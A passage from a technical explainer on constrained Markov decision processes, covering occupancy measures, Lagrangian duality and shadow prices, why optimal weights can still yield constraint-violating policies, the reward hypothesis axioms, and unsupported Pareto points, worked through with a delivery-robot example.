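$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a') + (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

together with x(s,a) ≥ 0. On the left is the share of time spent in s. On the right are the two ways of getting there, by arriving from another state (or staying put) or by starting in s.

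The converse also holds, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows. Given any x that satisfies these equations, let the agent choose action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)},$$

and do anything at all in states where the denominator is zero. For a fixed policy, the equations determine the time spent in each state completely. The policy's actual visits satisfy them and so does x, so the two must be equal. One consequence is that even a policy with a long memory has the same return and costs as some stationary policy, since its visits also satisfy the equations.

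The possible occupancy measures are therefore exactly the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. If such a set is bounded, it is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, like a cube. It is convex because any average of two solutions is also a solution. The argument requires the reward and the costs to share a discount factor, since otherwise one occupancy measure would not describe them all. With many different discount factors, even checking whether the thresholds are attainable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The blog post credits this result to a 2000 paper by Feinberg.

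### The shape of the front

A linear function maps a convex polytope to another convex polytope, so with one reward and one cost, the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex polygon. The Pareto front is part of its boundary. The robot's polygon is a triangle with corners at slow, medium and fast. Two of its sides form the bent line described earlier, and the third consists of mixtures of slow and fast.

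For discounted problems, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that deterministic policies produce all the corners, assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same for long-run averages, assuming that under every stationary policy the agent ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

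Luo and Pappas also show that neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures correspond to policies that differ in just one state. To reach a point on the edge between them, the agent only has to randomize in that state. The right probability depends on how much time each policy spends there. Suppose policies A and B differ only in what they do at one junction, where the robot spends 20% of its time under A and 40% under B. To produce an even mixture of the two occupancy measures, the robot must follow A's choice at the junction with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, rather than 1/2.

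This lets an algorithm compute a front without trying one weight after another. The algorithm of Li and colleagues solves one weighted problem to find a corner, then moves along the front by checking policies that differ in one state. With 100 states and three actions, each policy has 200 such neighbours. The algorithm requires a fully known MDP, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. The result also suggests that drawing the robot's front with only one bend is a simplification. If the slow and medium styles differ in speed at a hundred places, there are many deterministic policies between them, and the front may have many short edges.

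The coin toss is enough to show that the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex set, since a robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between two policies gets the average of their returns and of their costs. We can also use the occupancy measure to show that the agent doesn't have to remember the toss, and that the front has finitely many corners.

### From thresholds to weights

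Write v(d) for the best return within a threshold of d. Because the achievable pairs form a convex set, v is a concave function. As the threshold rises, each further unit of allowed cost adds the same amount of return as the one before, or less. At any point on the graph of a concave function, it is possible to draw a line that touches the graph there and lies nowhere below it, called a supporting line. Let λ* be the slope of such a line at the threshold d. Every policy's return is at most the best return at that policy's own cost, so

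$$J_r(\pi) \le v(J_c(\pi)) \le v(d) + \lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

The slope is not negative, because relaxing the threshold cannot lower the best return. Moving the cost to the left gives

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda^* J_c(\pi) \le v(d) - \lambda^* d \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The right-hand side is thus an upper bound on the weighted score. A solution π* of the constrained problem has a return of v(d) and a cost of at most d, so its score is at least equal to this bound. Therefore π* maximizes the weighted score with weight λ*, although other policies may tie with it.

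With a threshold of 2, the robot's best policy is to drive at medium speed on half the days and fast on the other half, which averages nine deliveries and two collisions. The line through this point with slope 1 is $J_r = 7 + J_c$. Medium and fast lie on the line (8 = 7 + 1 and 10 = 7 + 3), and slow lies below it (4 < 7), so λ* = 1. With this weight, medium, fast and the even mixture all score 7, while slow scores 4.

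The proof has one gap, because the supporting line can be vertical when the threshold equals the lowest attainable cost. Suppose the robot could choose any speed in a continuous range, and the most deliveries it could make with c expected collisions were √c. The slope of this front grows without limit as c approaches 0. With a weight of λ, the robot does best at 1/(4λ²) expected collisions, which is tiny for a large weight but never zero, so no finite weight matches a threshold of 0.

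The usual way to exclude this case is to assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, which requires some policy π₀ to have a cost strictly below d. Substituting π₀ into the inequality for the supporting line limits the slope:

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{v(d) - J_r(\pi_0)}{d - J_c(\pi_0)}.$$

With a threshold of 2 and the slow style as π₀, the denominator is 2. The designer may not know v(2), but it cannot exceed the 10 deliveries of an unconstrained robot, so the designer can rule out any weight above (10 − 4)/2 = 3.

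In a finite MDP, the front has finitely many edges, so a supporting line of finite slope always exists, even at the lowest attainable cost. A suitable weight therefore exists even without strict feasibility, but there may be no upper limit on the weights that work. For example, with a threshold of 0, any weight of 4 or more makes the slow style optimal.

### The linear program and its dual

For a finite MDP, the constrained problem is a linear program, the task of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure:

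$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

and the equations for visits. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, credits the linear programming approach for finite problems to Manne and describes its attraction. A problem that unfolds over time becomes a static one, and constraints on secondary costs, which are awkward for the usual method of dynamic programming, cause no special difficulty. If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and the MDP is small enough, standard software finds the best policy and λ* together. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience instead, and for this the weighted form is more convenient.

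The bridge between the two is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximizing L is the same as solving the weighted problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) shows how to include the threshold in the reward at each step. In the notation used here, the agent receives $r - \lambda(c - (1-\gamma)d)$, whose expected discounted total is L.

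The function g(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian L over all policies. A policy that meets the threshold has $J_c - d \le 0$, so for every λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore g(λ) ≥ v(d), and each weight gives an upper bound on the return of any policy within the threshold. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and v(d). For the robot with a threshold of 2, the bounds are as follows.

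| Weight λ | Slow: 4 + 2λ | Medium: 8 + λ | Fast: 10 − λ | Bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The lowest bound is 9, at a weight of 1. The even mixture of medium and fast makes nine deliveries, so the gap is zero, which is called strong duality. If the robot had to drive in one style all day, it could make only eight deliveries, and the gap would be 1. In general, the supporting line guarantees a zero gap, because the best weighted score with weight λ* is v(d) − λ*d, and adding back λ*d gives v(d).

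One can also think of this as a game in which an agent picks a policy to make L large and an opponent picks a weight to make it small. Gattami and colleagues build their learning algorithm on a game of this kind. For the even mixture, $J_c - d$ is zero, so L is 9 whatever weight the opponent picks. With a weight of 1, no policy can push L above 9. Neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, so the mixture and the weight of 1 form a saddle point.

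### A zero gap without convexity in the policy

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for agents with continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and strict feasibility. They stress that the result is not obvious because the problem is not convex, whereas Gattami and colleagues describe constrained MDPs as convex. Both are right because they refer to different variables. The return is a complicated function of the action probabilities, as the two gates illustrate, but a linear function of the occupancy measure. The duality gap is the difference between two optimal values, and these are the same whichever variables are used to describe the policies.

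The proof by Paternain and colleagues avoids averaging action probabilities. Take two thresholds $d_1$ and $d_2$ for which solutions exist, with best policies π₁ and π₂, and choose a share m between 0 and 1. Because the occupancy measures form a convex set (a result they take from earlier work by Borkar), some policy has the occupancy measure $m\nu_{\pi_1} + (1-m)\nu_{\pi_2}$. By linearity its cost is at most $md_1 + (1-m)d_2$ and its return is exactly $mv(d_1) + (1-m)v(d_2)$. The best policy for the averaged threshold must do at least as well, so

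$$v(md_1 + (1-m)d_2) \ge m\,v(d_1) + (1-m)\,v(d_2).$$

This is the definition of a concave function. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and strict feasibility together imply a zero duality gap. The supporting-line argument above is the geometric version of the same two steps.

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that certain problems with a countable number of states, including discounted ones, have no duality gap. Paternain and colleagues wanted to justify the algorithms that deep reinforcement learning researchers were using, and they also bounded the gap for policies with limited flexibility, such as neural networks.

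They illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shortest route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each weight, the gap nearly vanished as they adjusted the weight. When they replaced the exact computation with single steps of a learning algorithm, which is closer to what happens in practice, the gap shrank more slowly. The agent ended up taking the safe bridge in both cases. The example is small, but the theorem didn't need experimental support.

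Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and thresholds "trace the same Pareto front". They add that the relation between the two is not trivial and that thresholds are often much easier to specify.

### What the multiplier measures

Since λ* is the slope of the front, it measures how much return the designer gives up for each unit of cost removed. With a threshold of 2, λ* is 1, so lowering the threshold to 1.9 reduces deliveries from 9 to 8.9, and raising it to 2.1 increases them to 9.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot mixes slow and medium driving evenly and makes six deliveries. Here λ* is 4, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 reduces deliveries by 0.4. Economists would call λ* a shadow price. It is measured in units of reward per collision, so it doubles if the designer doubles the reward for each delivery.

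At a bend in the front, the tradeoff between deliveries and collisions differs by direction. At a threshold of 1, raising the threshold slightly gains one delivery per additional collision, while lowering it slightly loses four deliveries per collision avoided. Any λ* from 1 to 4 is therefore the slope of a supporting line at that point.

A designer can use λ* to check a threshold after training. Suppose, as before, that a collision costs as much to repair as one and a half deliveries bring in. With a threshold of 0.5, the owner gives up four deliveries to avoid each additional collision, so the threshold is too strict on financial grounds. With a threshold of 2, the robot gains only one delivery for each additional collision, which loses money, so the threshold is too loose. If the collisions might injure people, the owner may well want the stricter threshold anyway, but will know how much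 income it gives up.

The designer cannot normally do this calculation in advance. The slope depends on what the agent can do, and so on the transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning normally assumes are unknown. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason why the right weights are hard to choose.

### One threshold for many weights, one weight for many thresholds

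The robot's front is simple enough to list every threshold with its best policy and its weights.

| Threshold d | Best policy | Deliveries v(d) | Matching weights λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | 4 | 4 or more |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mixture of slow and medium | 4 + 4d | 4 |
| 1 | Medium | 8 | 1 to 4 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mixture of medium and fast | 7 + d | 1 |
| 3 | Fast | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 3 | Fast | 10 | 0 |

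A single threshold can match many weights, and the reverse is also true. A threshold of 1 matches every weight from 1 to 4, because the supporting line can pivot around the corner at medium. A weight of 4 matches every threshold from 0 to 1, because the line lies along the whole edge from slow to medium. A designer who chose a threshold of 0.2 and another who chose 0.8 would therefore both have to use a weight of 4, although the second accepts four times as many collisions.

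The Pareto front of a finite MDP always has straight edges, unless one policy is best on every measure and the front is a single point. Thresholds and weights would match one to one on a smooth curve without corners or straight edges, but they don't here. The equivalence is therefore between the two sets of optimal policies, and it doesn't provide a formula for converting a weight into a threshold.

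Small changes to the threshold and the weight also have different effects. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 moves the best policy steadily from medium to fast. Lowering the weight from just under 4 has no effect until it falls below 1, when collisions jump from one a day to three.

### Several constraints

Everything above extends to k costs. Each cost has its own threshold $d_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i^*$, and the achievable combinations of return and costs form a convex polytope in k + 1 dimensions. In place of the supporting line there is a supporting hyperplane, which for two costs is an ordinary flat plane that touches the polytope from above. The inequality becomes

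$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i^* J_{c_i}(\pi) \le v(d_1,\dots,d_k) - \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i^* d_i .$$

For a constrained optimum π*, the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side by $\sum_i \lambda_i^*\,(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi^*))$. The inequality doesn't allow any excess, and none of the terms in this sum is negative, so each of them must be zero:

$$\lambda_i^*\,\bigl(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi^*)\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

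If a policy stays strictly below one of its thresholds, the multiplier on that constraint is zero. This property is called complementary slackness. It holds because the multiplier measures how much extra return the agent would get from a looser limit, and loosening a limit that the agent isn't using up brings no extra return.

Suppose the robot uses 2 kWh of electricity a day when driving slowly, 3 at medium speed and 6 when driving fast, and the limit on collisions is 2. The even mixture of medium and fast uses 4.5 kWh, so an electricity limit of 5 kWh doesn't change the solution, and the multipliers are 1 for collisions and 0 for electricity. If the electricity limit is 3.9 kWh, the robot can drive fast on only 30% of days. It then makes 8.6 deliveries and has 1.6 collisions, so the collision limit is slack and its multiplier is 0. The multiplier for electricity is 2/3, since moving from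 medium to fast adds two deliveries and uses 3 kWh more.

At a limit of exactly 4.5 kWh, both constraints are tight. Any pair of non-negative multipliers with $2\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2 = 2$ makes medium and fast equally good and better than slow. Two such pairs are $\lambda_1 = 1, \lambda_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.4$. Both fit the same pair of thresholds, although a designer comparing training runs with these weights might think they reflected quite different views about collisions.

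Everett's original condition required every cost to equal its threshold exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, relaxed it to allow slack wherever the multiplier is zero. Their main aim was to find the multipliers, a problem Everett had left largely unresolved for two or more constraints. Their method solves a weighted problem, adds the solution to a list, and uses a small linear program to find the best mixture of the listed solutions that meets the thresholds. The linear program also produces a multiplier for each constraint, and these multipliers become the next weights. The search stops when no new solution scores higher than those on the list.

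For the robot, suppose the list starts with slow and fast, and the threshold is two collisions. The best mixture drives fast on two days in three and makes eight deliveries, and the slope between the two styles gives a weight of 2. With this weight, slow and fast both score 4, but medium scores 6, so medium joins the list. The best mixture is now half medium and half fast, and the new weight is 1. At this weight, no style scores higher than medium or fast, so the search ends after two rounds with the right mixture.

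Brooks and Geoffrion note that with finitely many options, the method always finishes in a finite number of steps. The final mixture needs at most one more solution than there are constraints, so two driving styles are enough for one limit and three for two. Luo and Pappas get the same count for MDPs, where any point on the front of a problem with K objectives (the return plus K − 1 costs) is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies.

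## Why the right weights can still give the wrong policy

Strong duality means that the two formulations have the same optimal value, but it does not guarantee that they have the same set of best policies. A designer who knows λ* exactly and trains an agent perfectly on the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ can still get a policy that breaks the constraint or makes too few deliveries.

### Policies that tie with the optimum

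Every constrained optimum maximizes the weighted score at λ*, but as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, other policies can maximize it too.

With a threshold of 2, for example, the robot's λ* is 1, and medium, fast and every mixture of the two all score 7. But only the even mixture solves the constrained problem, because a larger share of fast days breaks the limit and a smaller share makes fewer deliveries than the limit allows.

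Since all maximizers at λ* have the same score, v(d) − λ*d, each of them satisfies

$$J_r(\pi) = v(d) + \lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

If λ* is positive, a maximizer therefore solves the constrained problem only if its cost equals the threshold. The designer can check this by measuring the cost, but if the check fails, they don't know which of the tied policies to use instead.

Knowing the weight more precisely doesn't help either. The robot always drives fast when the weight is just below 1 and never does when it is just above 1, so collisions stay far from 2 however close the weight is to 1. At exactly 1, an algorithm that only maximizes the score may return any of the tied policies. Many standard algorithms produce deterministic policies, which here means always driving at medium speed or always driving fast, and both are wrong.

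In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. She can avoid being exploited only by also playing each move with equal probability.

In the game over the Lagrangian, the agent plays Alice's role and the opponent, who picks the weight, plays Bob's. If the robot always drives fast, the opponent can lower the Lagrangian without limit by raising the weight. If it always drives at medium speed, the opponent can lower the Lagrangian from 9 to 8 by choosing a weight of zero. Only the even mixture gives the opponent no way to lower it. A constrained optimum has to do well against λ* and also prevent the opponent from lowering the Lagrangian by changing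 the weight.

### Two states and an uncertain start

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. On the right, the agent can only stay, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. On the left, it can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The average cost must not exceed the threshold of 0, so the negative cost from starting on the right has to offset, on average, the cost of moving there from the left. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

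Suppose the agent has a 0.75 chance of starting on the left, and let p be the probability that it stays there. Then

$$J_r = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75p,$$

$$J_c = 0.75(1-p) - 0.25 = 0.5 - 0.75p.$$

The constraint $J_c \le 0$ requires p to be at least 2/3. The return falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 2/3, with a return of 0.5. Always moving right would break the constraint, and always staying left would return only 0.25, so randomizing doubles the best return a deterministic policy can achieve within the constraint.

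The weighted score is

$$J_r - \lambda J_c = 1 - 0.5\lambda + 0.75(\lambda - 1)p.$$

The agent does best to move right every time if the weight is below 1, and to stay left every time if it is above 1. So λ* is 1. At that weight, the penalty of 1 for moving right cancels the reward of 1, so the score is 0.5 for every p.

The optimum also depends on the probability β that the agent starts on the left. The same calculation gives p = (2β − 1)/β when β is above one half, and p = 0 otherwise.

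| Chance of starting left (β) | Best probability of staying left | Best return | Matching weights λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 or more |

This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is best from every starting state and therefore for every distribution over starting states. Under a constraint, the best behaviour on the left depends on how often the agent starts on the right, because those starts supply the credits. The weight is 1 for every β strictly between 0.5 and 1, so knowing it does not help in choosing p.

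A different single reward wouldn't fix this either, as long as the states and actions stay the same. If a single reward makes it optimal to randomize between two actions in a state the agent visits, both actions must be equally good, since otherwise the agent could do better by dropping the worse one. A single reward can therefore make p = 2/3 optimal, but not better than every alternative.

### Watching two regions

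Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built an example in which the correct weights contain no information about the task. An agent must monitor two regions, R1 and R2, spending at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise be at a base, R0, as much as possible. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to base, but it can't go directly to the other region. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base, and all quantities are long-run averages.

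Under the optimal policy, the agent chooses between its two available actions with equal probability in each place. It then spends a third of its time in each of the three places. No policy can do better, because the two requirements leave at most a third of its time for the base.

In the weighted version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The weights are bonuses for time in a region, which amount to penalties on time away from it. The following table also covers the boundary cases, which are not in the paper.

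| Weights | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Alternates between the base and the region with the larger weight, or either region if they are equal | The two regions together get half its time instead of two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R1 forever | R2 gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R2 forever | R1 gets no time |
| One weight equal to 1, the other lower | Anything that avoids the region with the lower weight | That region gets no time |
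| Equal and above 1 | Settles forever in either region | The base gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything at all | Every policy has the same score |

Only the last row includes the optimal policy. This policy takes each available action some of the time, so it can maximize reward only if all the actions tie. Staying in R1 earns λ₁ per step, while going back and forth between R1 and the base earns (1 + λ₁)/2 per step. These are equal only if λ₁ = 1, and the same comparison gives λ₂ = 1. But with these weights the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, so it has nothing to learn from. If λ₁ is even 1% higher, for example, the agent moves into R1 and never leaves.

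In the row with equal weights above 1, an agent that starts at the base could toss a fair coin, go to one of the regions and stay there for good. In expectation it would spend half its time in each region, so it would meet both requirements. Yet on every run it would leave one region unwatched and never return to the base.

Some policies that maximize the score do meet the requirements of problems like this one, so the claim in the paper's introduction that no fixed weights can ensure such a policy is slightly too strong. The example proves only that no weights make the constrained optimum the only maximizer, so a learner could reach it only by luck or with help from something other than the weighted reward. The remedies are to average the policies from training, or to let the weights keep changing and include them in the agent's state.

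Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be common because a constrained problem often needs a randomized policy, while an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal one. When the constrained problem does need a randomized policy, the weighted problem at λ* has at least two maximizers, one deterministic and one randomized.

### The scalarization fallacy and when it is harmless

Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy, and *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name. It is sound to find the optimal multipliers, use them to merge the reward and costs into one fixed reward, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The fallacy is to expect that solution to solve the constrained problem as well.

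Moskovitz and colleagues note an exception for thresholds close to the lowest or highest cost the agent can have. They give an informal argument. If the threshold is at the lowest possible cost, an algorithm that raises the weight after every violation keeps raising it until the cost dominates the reward. If the threshold is at the highest possible cost, the weight falls to zero and the constraint has no effect. In both cases one signal dominates, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can reasonably solve the problem.

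With weights between the extremes, a simulated two-legged walker was trained to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The desired behaviour was between these two extremes.

The delivery robot fits this pattern. With a threshold of 0 and any weight above 4, slow is the only maximizer, and with a threshold above 3 and a weight of zero, fast is. Less extreme thresholds can be harmless too. With a threshold of one collision, which is nowhere near either end of the range, and any weight strictly between 1 and 4, medium is the only maximizer. Whether a threshold is harmless depends on whether the best policy at λ* is unique. If it is, that policy must be the constrained optimum, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out.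 For the robot, the best policy is unique at the corners of the front but not along the edges.

In a finite MDP, a threshold chosen without regard to the front will nearly always fall on an edge. The harm depends on the edge's length. If the threshold is 2 collisions and the edge runs from 1.98 to 2.03, every maximizer exceeds the limit by at most 0.03 collisions and, by the formula above, loses at most 0.02λ* deliveries, which few designers would care about. The harm can be much larger in the robot's example, where the edge runs from 1 to 3, and in the monitoring problem, where every policy ties. On a smoothly curved front without straight edges, such as the one where c collisions allow √c deliveries, each weight leads to a single combination of return and cost, so the problem doesn't arise.

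Changing the objective can also break the ties. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of how the best policy changes when the reward changes, with language models as its main application. It proves that entropy regularization makes the policy stable again, but also more random. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and entropy regularization adds a bonus for it to the score.

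Suppose the robot picks a style each morning and receives such a bonus, with a coefficient of 1. Its best policy is then to choose each style with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With a weight of about 0.954, it drives slowly on 2% of days, at medium speed on 47% and fast on 51%, averaging two collisions and 8.93 deliveries a day. This mixture is now the only maximizer, and small errors in the weight change it only slightly. However, the robot gives up 0.07 deliveries a day, mostly because it sometimes drives slowly unnecessarily, and the weight the designer has to find no longer equals λ*.

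### A coin toss that beats both of its outcomes

With a threshold of 2, tossing a coin between medium and fast is strictly better than choosing either. Fast is unacceptable, medium makes eight deliveries, and the coin toss averages nine within the limit. A person who ranks options by expected utility can't have this preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes and so can't exceed the higher one. This holds for any utilities, not just weighted sums of deliveries and collisions.

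The reward hypothesis concerns exactly this kind of ranking, because an expected sum of rewards is an expected utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to determine precisely when the hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to characterize expected utility:

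- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a utility for every history, but not a reward that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to guarantee such a reward. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, called the discount, which depends only on the added step. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward for each step, discounted in this way,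 represents it.

The robot's constraint violates independence. With a threshold of 2, compare medium and fast, and then mix each of them evenly with slow.

| Option | Deliveries a day | Collisions a day | Within a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 3 | No |
| Half medium, half slow | 6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half fast, half slow | 7 | 1.5 | Yes |

Medium is better than fast, but a mix of half fast days and half slow days is better than a mix of half medium days and half slow days, because the slow days leave enough of the allowance unused to make the fast days acceptable.

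Bowling and colleagues get the same reversal with an agent that chooses L or R twice. The histories LL and RL each earn 1, and RR earns nothing. A second signal is −1 for LL and RL and +1 for RR, and its average must not be negative. An even mixture of RL and RR is better than LL, because LL breaks this constraint. When each option is mixed evenly with RR, both meet the constraint, but the order reverses because the option that began as a mixture now earns 0.25 and the one that began as LL earns 0.5.

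Continuity fails as well. The even mixture of medium and fast is better than medium, and medium is better than fast. But the even mixture already uses up the whole allowance, so adding any fast days at all breaks the limit and drops it below medium. No proportion makes the two equally good. (The corresponding example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains a slip, since it treats RR as unacceptable although the accompanying table makes it acceptable. The argument works if LL replaces RR as the unacceptable option.)

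### A counterexample, or a preference to give up

Szepesvári takes constraints as evidence against the reward hypothesis. Designers want to solve constrained problems, and combining the rewards is not enough to solve them, so the hypothesis appears limiting when there are such constraints. He still considers research on single rewards useful, because methods for ordinary MDPs can make up much of an algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights.

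Bowling and colleagues describe the same facts differently, saying that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes, which the axioms define. They neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, and they don't tell designers to stop using constraints. But someone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality can go further and conclude that a constraint on an expected value expresses a preference that nobody should have.

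The two-state example shows the appeal of this second view. An agent that is certain to start on the left should never move right. An agent that had a 25% chance of starting on the right, but started on the left, should move with probability 1/3. Both agents are now in the same place with the same options, and they differ only in that the second could have started on the right. If the designer solved the problem again after seeing the second agent start on the left, the answer would be to stay. Similarly, when the robot's morning coin toss comes up fast, the expected number of collisions that day is three. A designer who applied the limit of two to that day alone would cancel the plan.

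The opposing view is more convincing when the limit applies to a long-run average. An owner who allows an average of two collisions a day over a year would be just as happy if the robot alternated between medium and fast days as if it chose by coin toss. It then makes sense to evaluate the whole year as one outcome, and the owner's utility might drop sharply once the total passes 730 collisions. Such preferences can satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward can then represent them if it may depend on the entire history, and here adding the number of collisions so far to the state would be enough.

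This yearly utility is still not equivalent to the original constraint. It penalizes the risk of an unlucky year with 800 collisions, while a threshold on the expected total allows that risk if other years compensate. The yearly utility is probably better for an owner with a yearly budget, for whom the threshold on the expectation was only a convenient approximation.

More memory doesn't make the original constraint compatible with expected utility, though it does help with some other tasks that a single reward cannot express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist even without constraints. In one example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, the agent must choose different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. That preference breaks only the fifth axiom, and enlarging the state fixes the problem. A threshold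 on an expected value breaks independence instead, however detailed the description of each history is.

The objection to the coin toss seems strong for a one-off decision, and a designer would do better to apply the limit to each outcome or penalize the harm in the reward. For a decision repeated many times, the mixture is a reasonable way to stay within a budget. Even then, as Szepesvári notes, randomization can be hard to justify to the people it affects, because it raises questions of accountability and makes individual decisions hard to explain. If the robot had an accident on a fast day, for example, its owner would have to explain that a coin toss had set its speed.

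## When no weights reproduce the constrained optimum

At λ*, the constrained optimum at least ties for the best weighted score. This result depends on the agent being allowed to mix policies, which makes the set of achievable return and cost pairs convex, and on every limit applying to an expected total. When either condition fails, the policy the designer wants may not have the best weighted score at any weight.

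### A robot that may not randomize

Suppose the delivery robot must keep to one style every day. It has also learned brisk driving, which results in 8.5 deliveries and 2 collisions a day.

| Style | Deliveries a day | Collisions a day | Score, weight 0.4 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 1 | 7.6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Brisk | 8.5 | 2 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
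| Fast | 10 | 3 | 8.8 | 7 | 5.2 |

With a threshold of 2, brisk is the best choice, because fast exceeds the threshold and medium makes half a delivery fewer. With a weight λ, brisk beats medium only if 8.5 − 2λ > 8 − λ, which requires λ < 0.5. It beats fast only if 8.5 − 2λ > 10 − 3λ, which requires λ > 1.5, so no weight makes brisk the best choice.

This shows up as a duality gap. With a threshold of 2, brisk has a Lagrangian of 8.5 at every weight, so adding it doesn't change the lowest bound of 9 found earlier for the other three styles. The robot can make only 8.5 deliveries within the limit, so the gap is 0.5. On a plot of deliveries against collisions, brisk lies half a delivery below the straight line from medium to fast.

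Brisk is an unsupported point. It is on the Pareto front of the four styles, since none of the others dominates it, but no choice of weights makes it optimal. If the robot may randomize, brisk is no longer on the front, because the even mixture of medium and fast makes nine deliveries with the same two collisions. Banning randomization therefore reduces deliveries by half a delivery a day, unless the robot may alternate between medium and fast days. Its behaviour then depends on the day as well as on its surroundings.

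Thresholds can pick out every point on the front, supported or not. If the threshold is set at the cost of a policy on the front, no other policy within that threshold can have a higher return, because such a policy would dominate the one on the front. This argument doesn't need convexity, but it doesn't provide a way to find the policy, and an algorithm that searches by adjusting a weight will never settle on brisk.

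### Scores that are not weighted sums

A designer can reach unsupported points with a single score if the score is not linear. The best-known example is Chebyshev scalarization. It starts from an ideal point, such as 10 deliveries and no collisions, and measures how far each policy falls short of it on each objective. The best policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \; \max\{\,10 - J_r(\pi),\; w\,J_c(\pi)\,\}.$$

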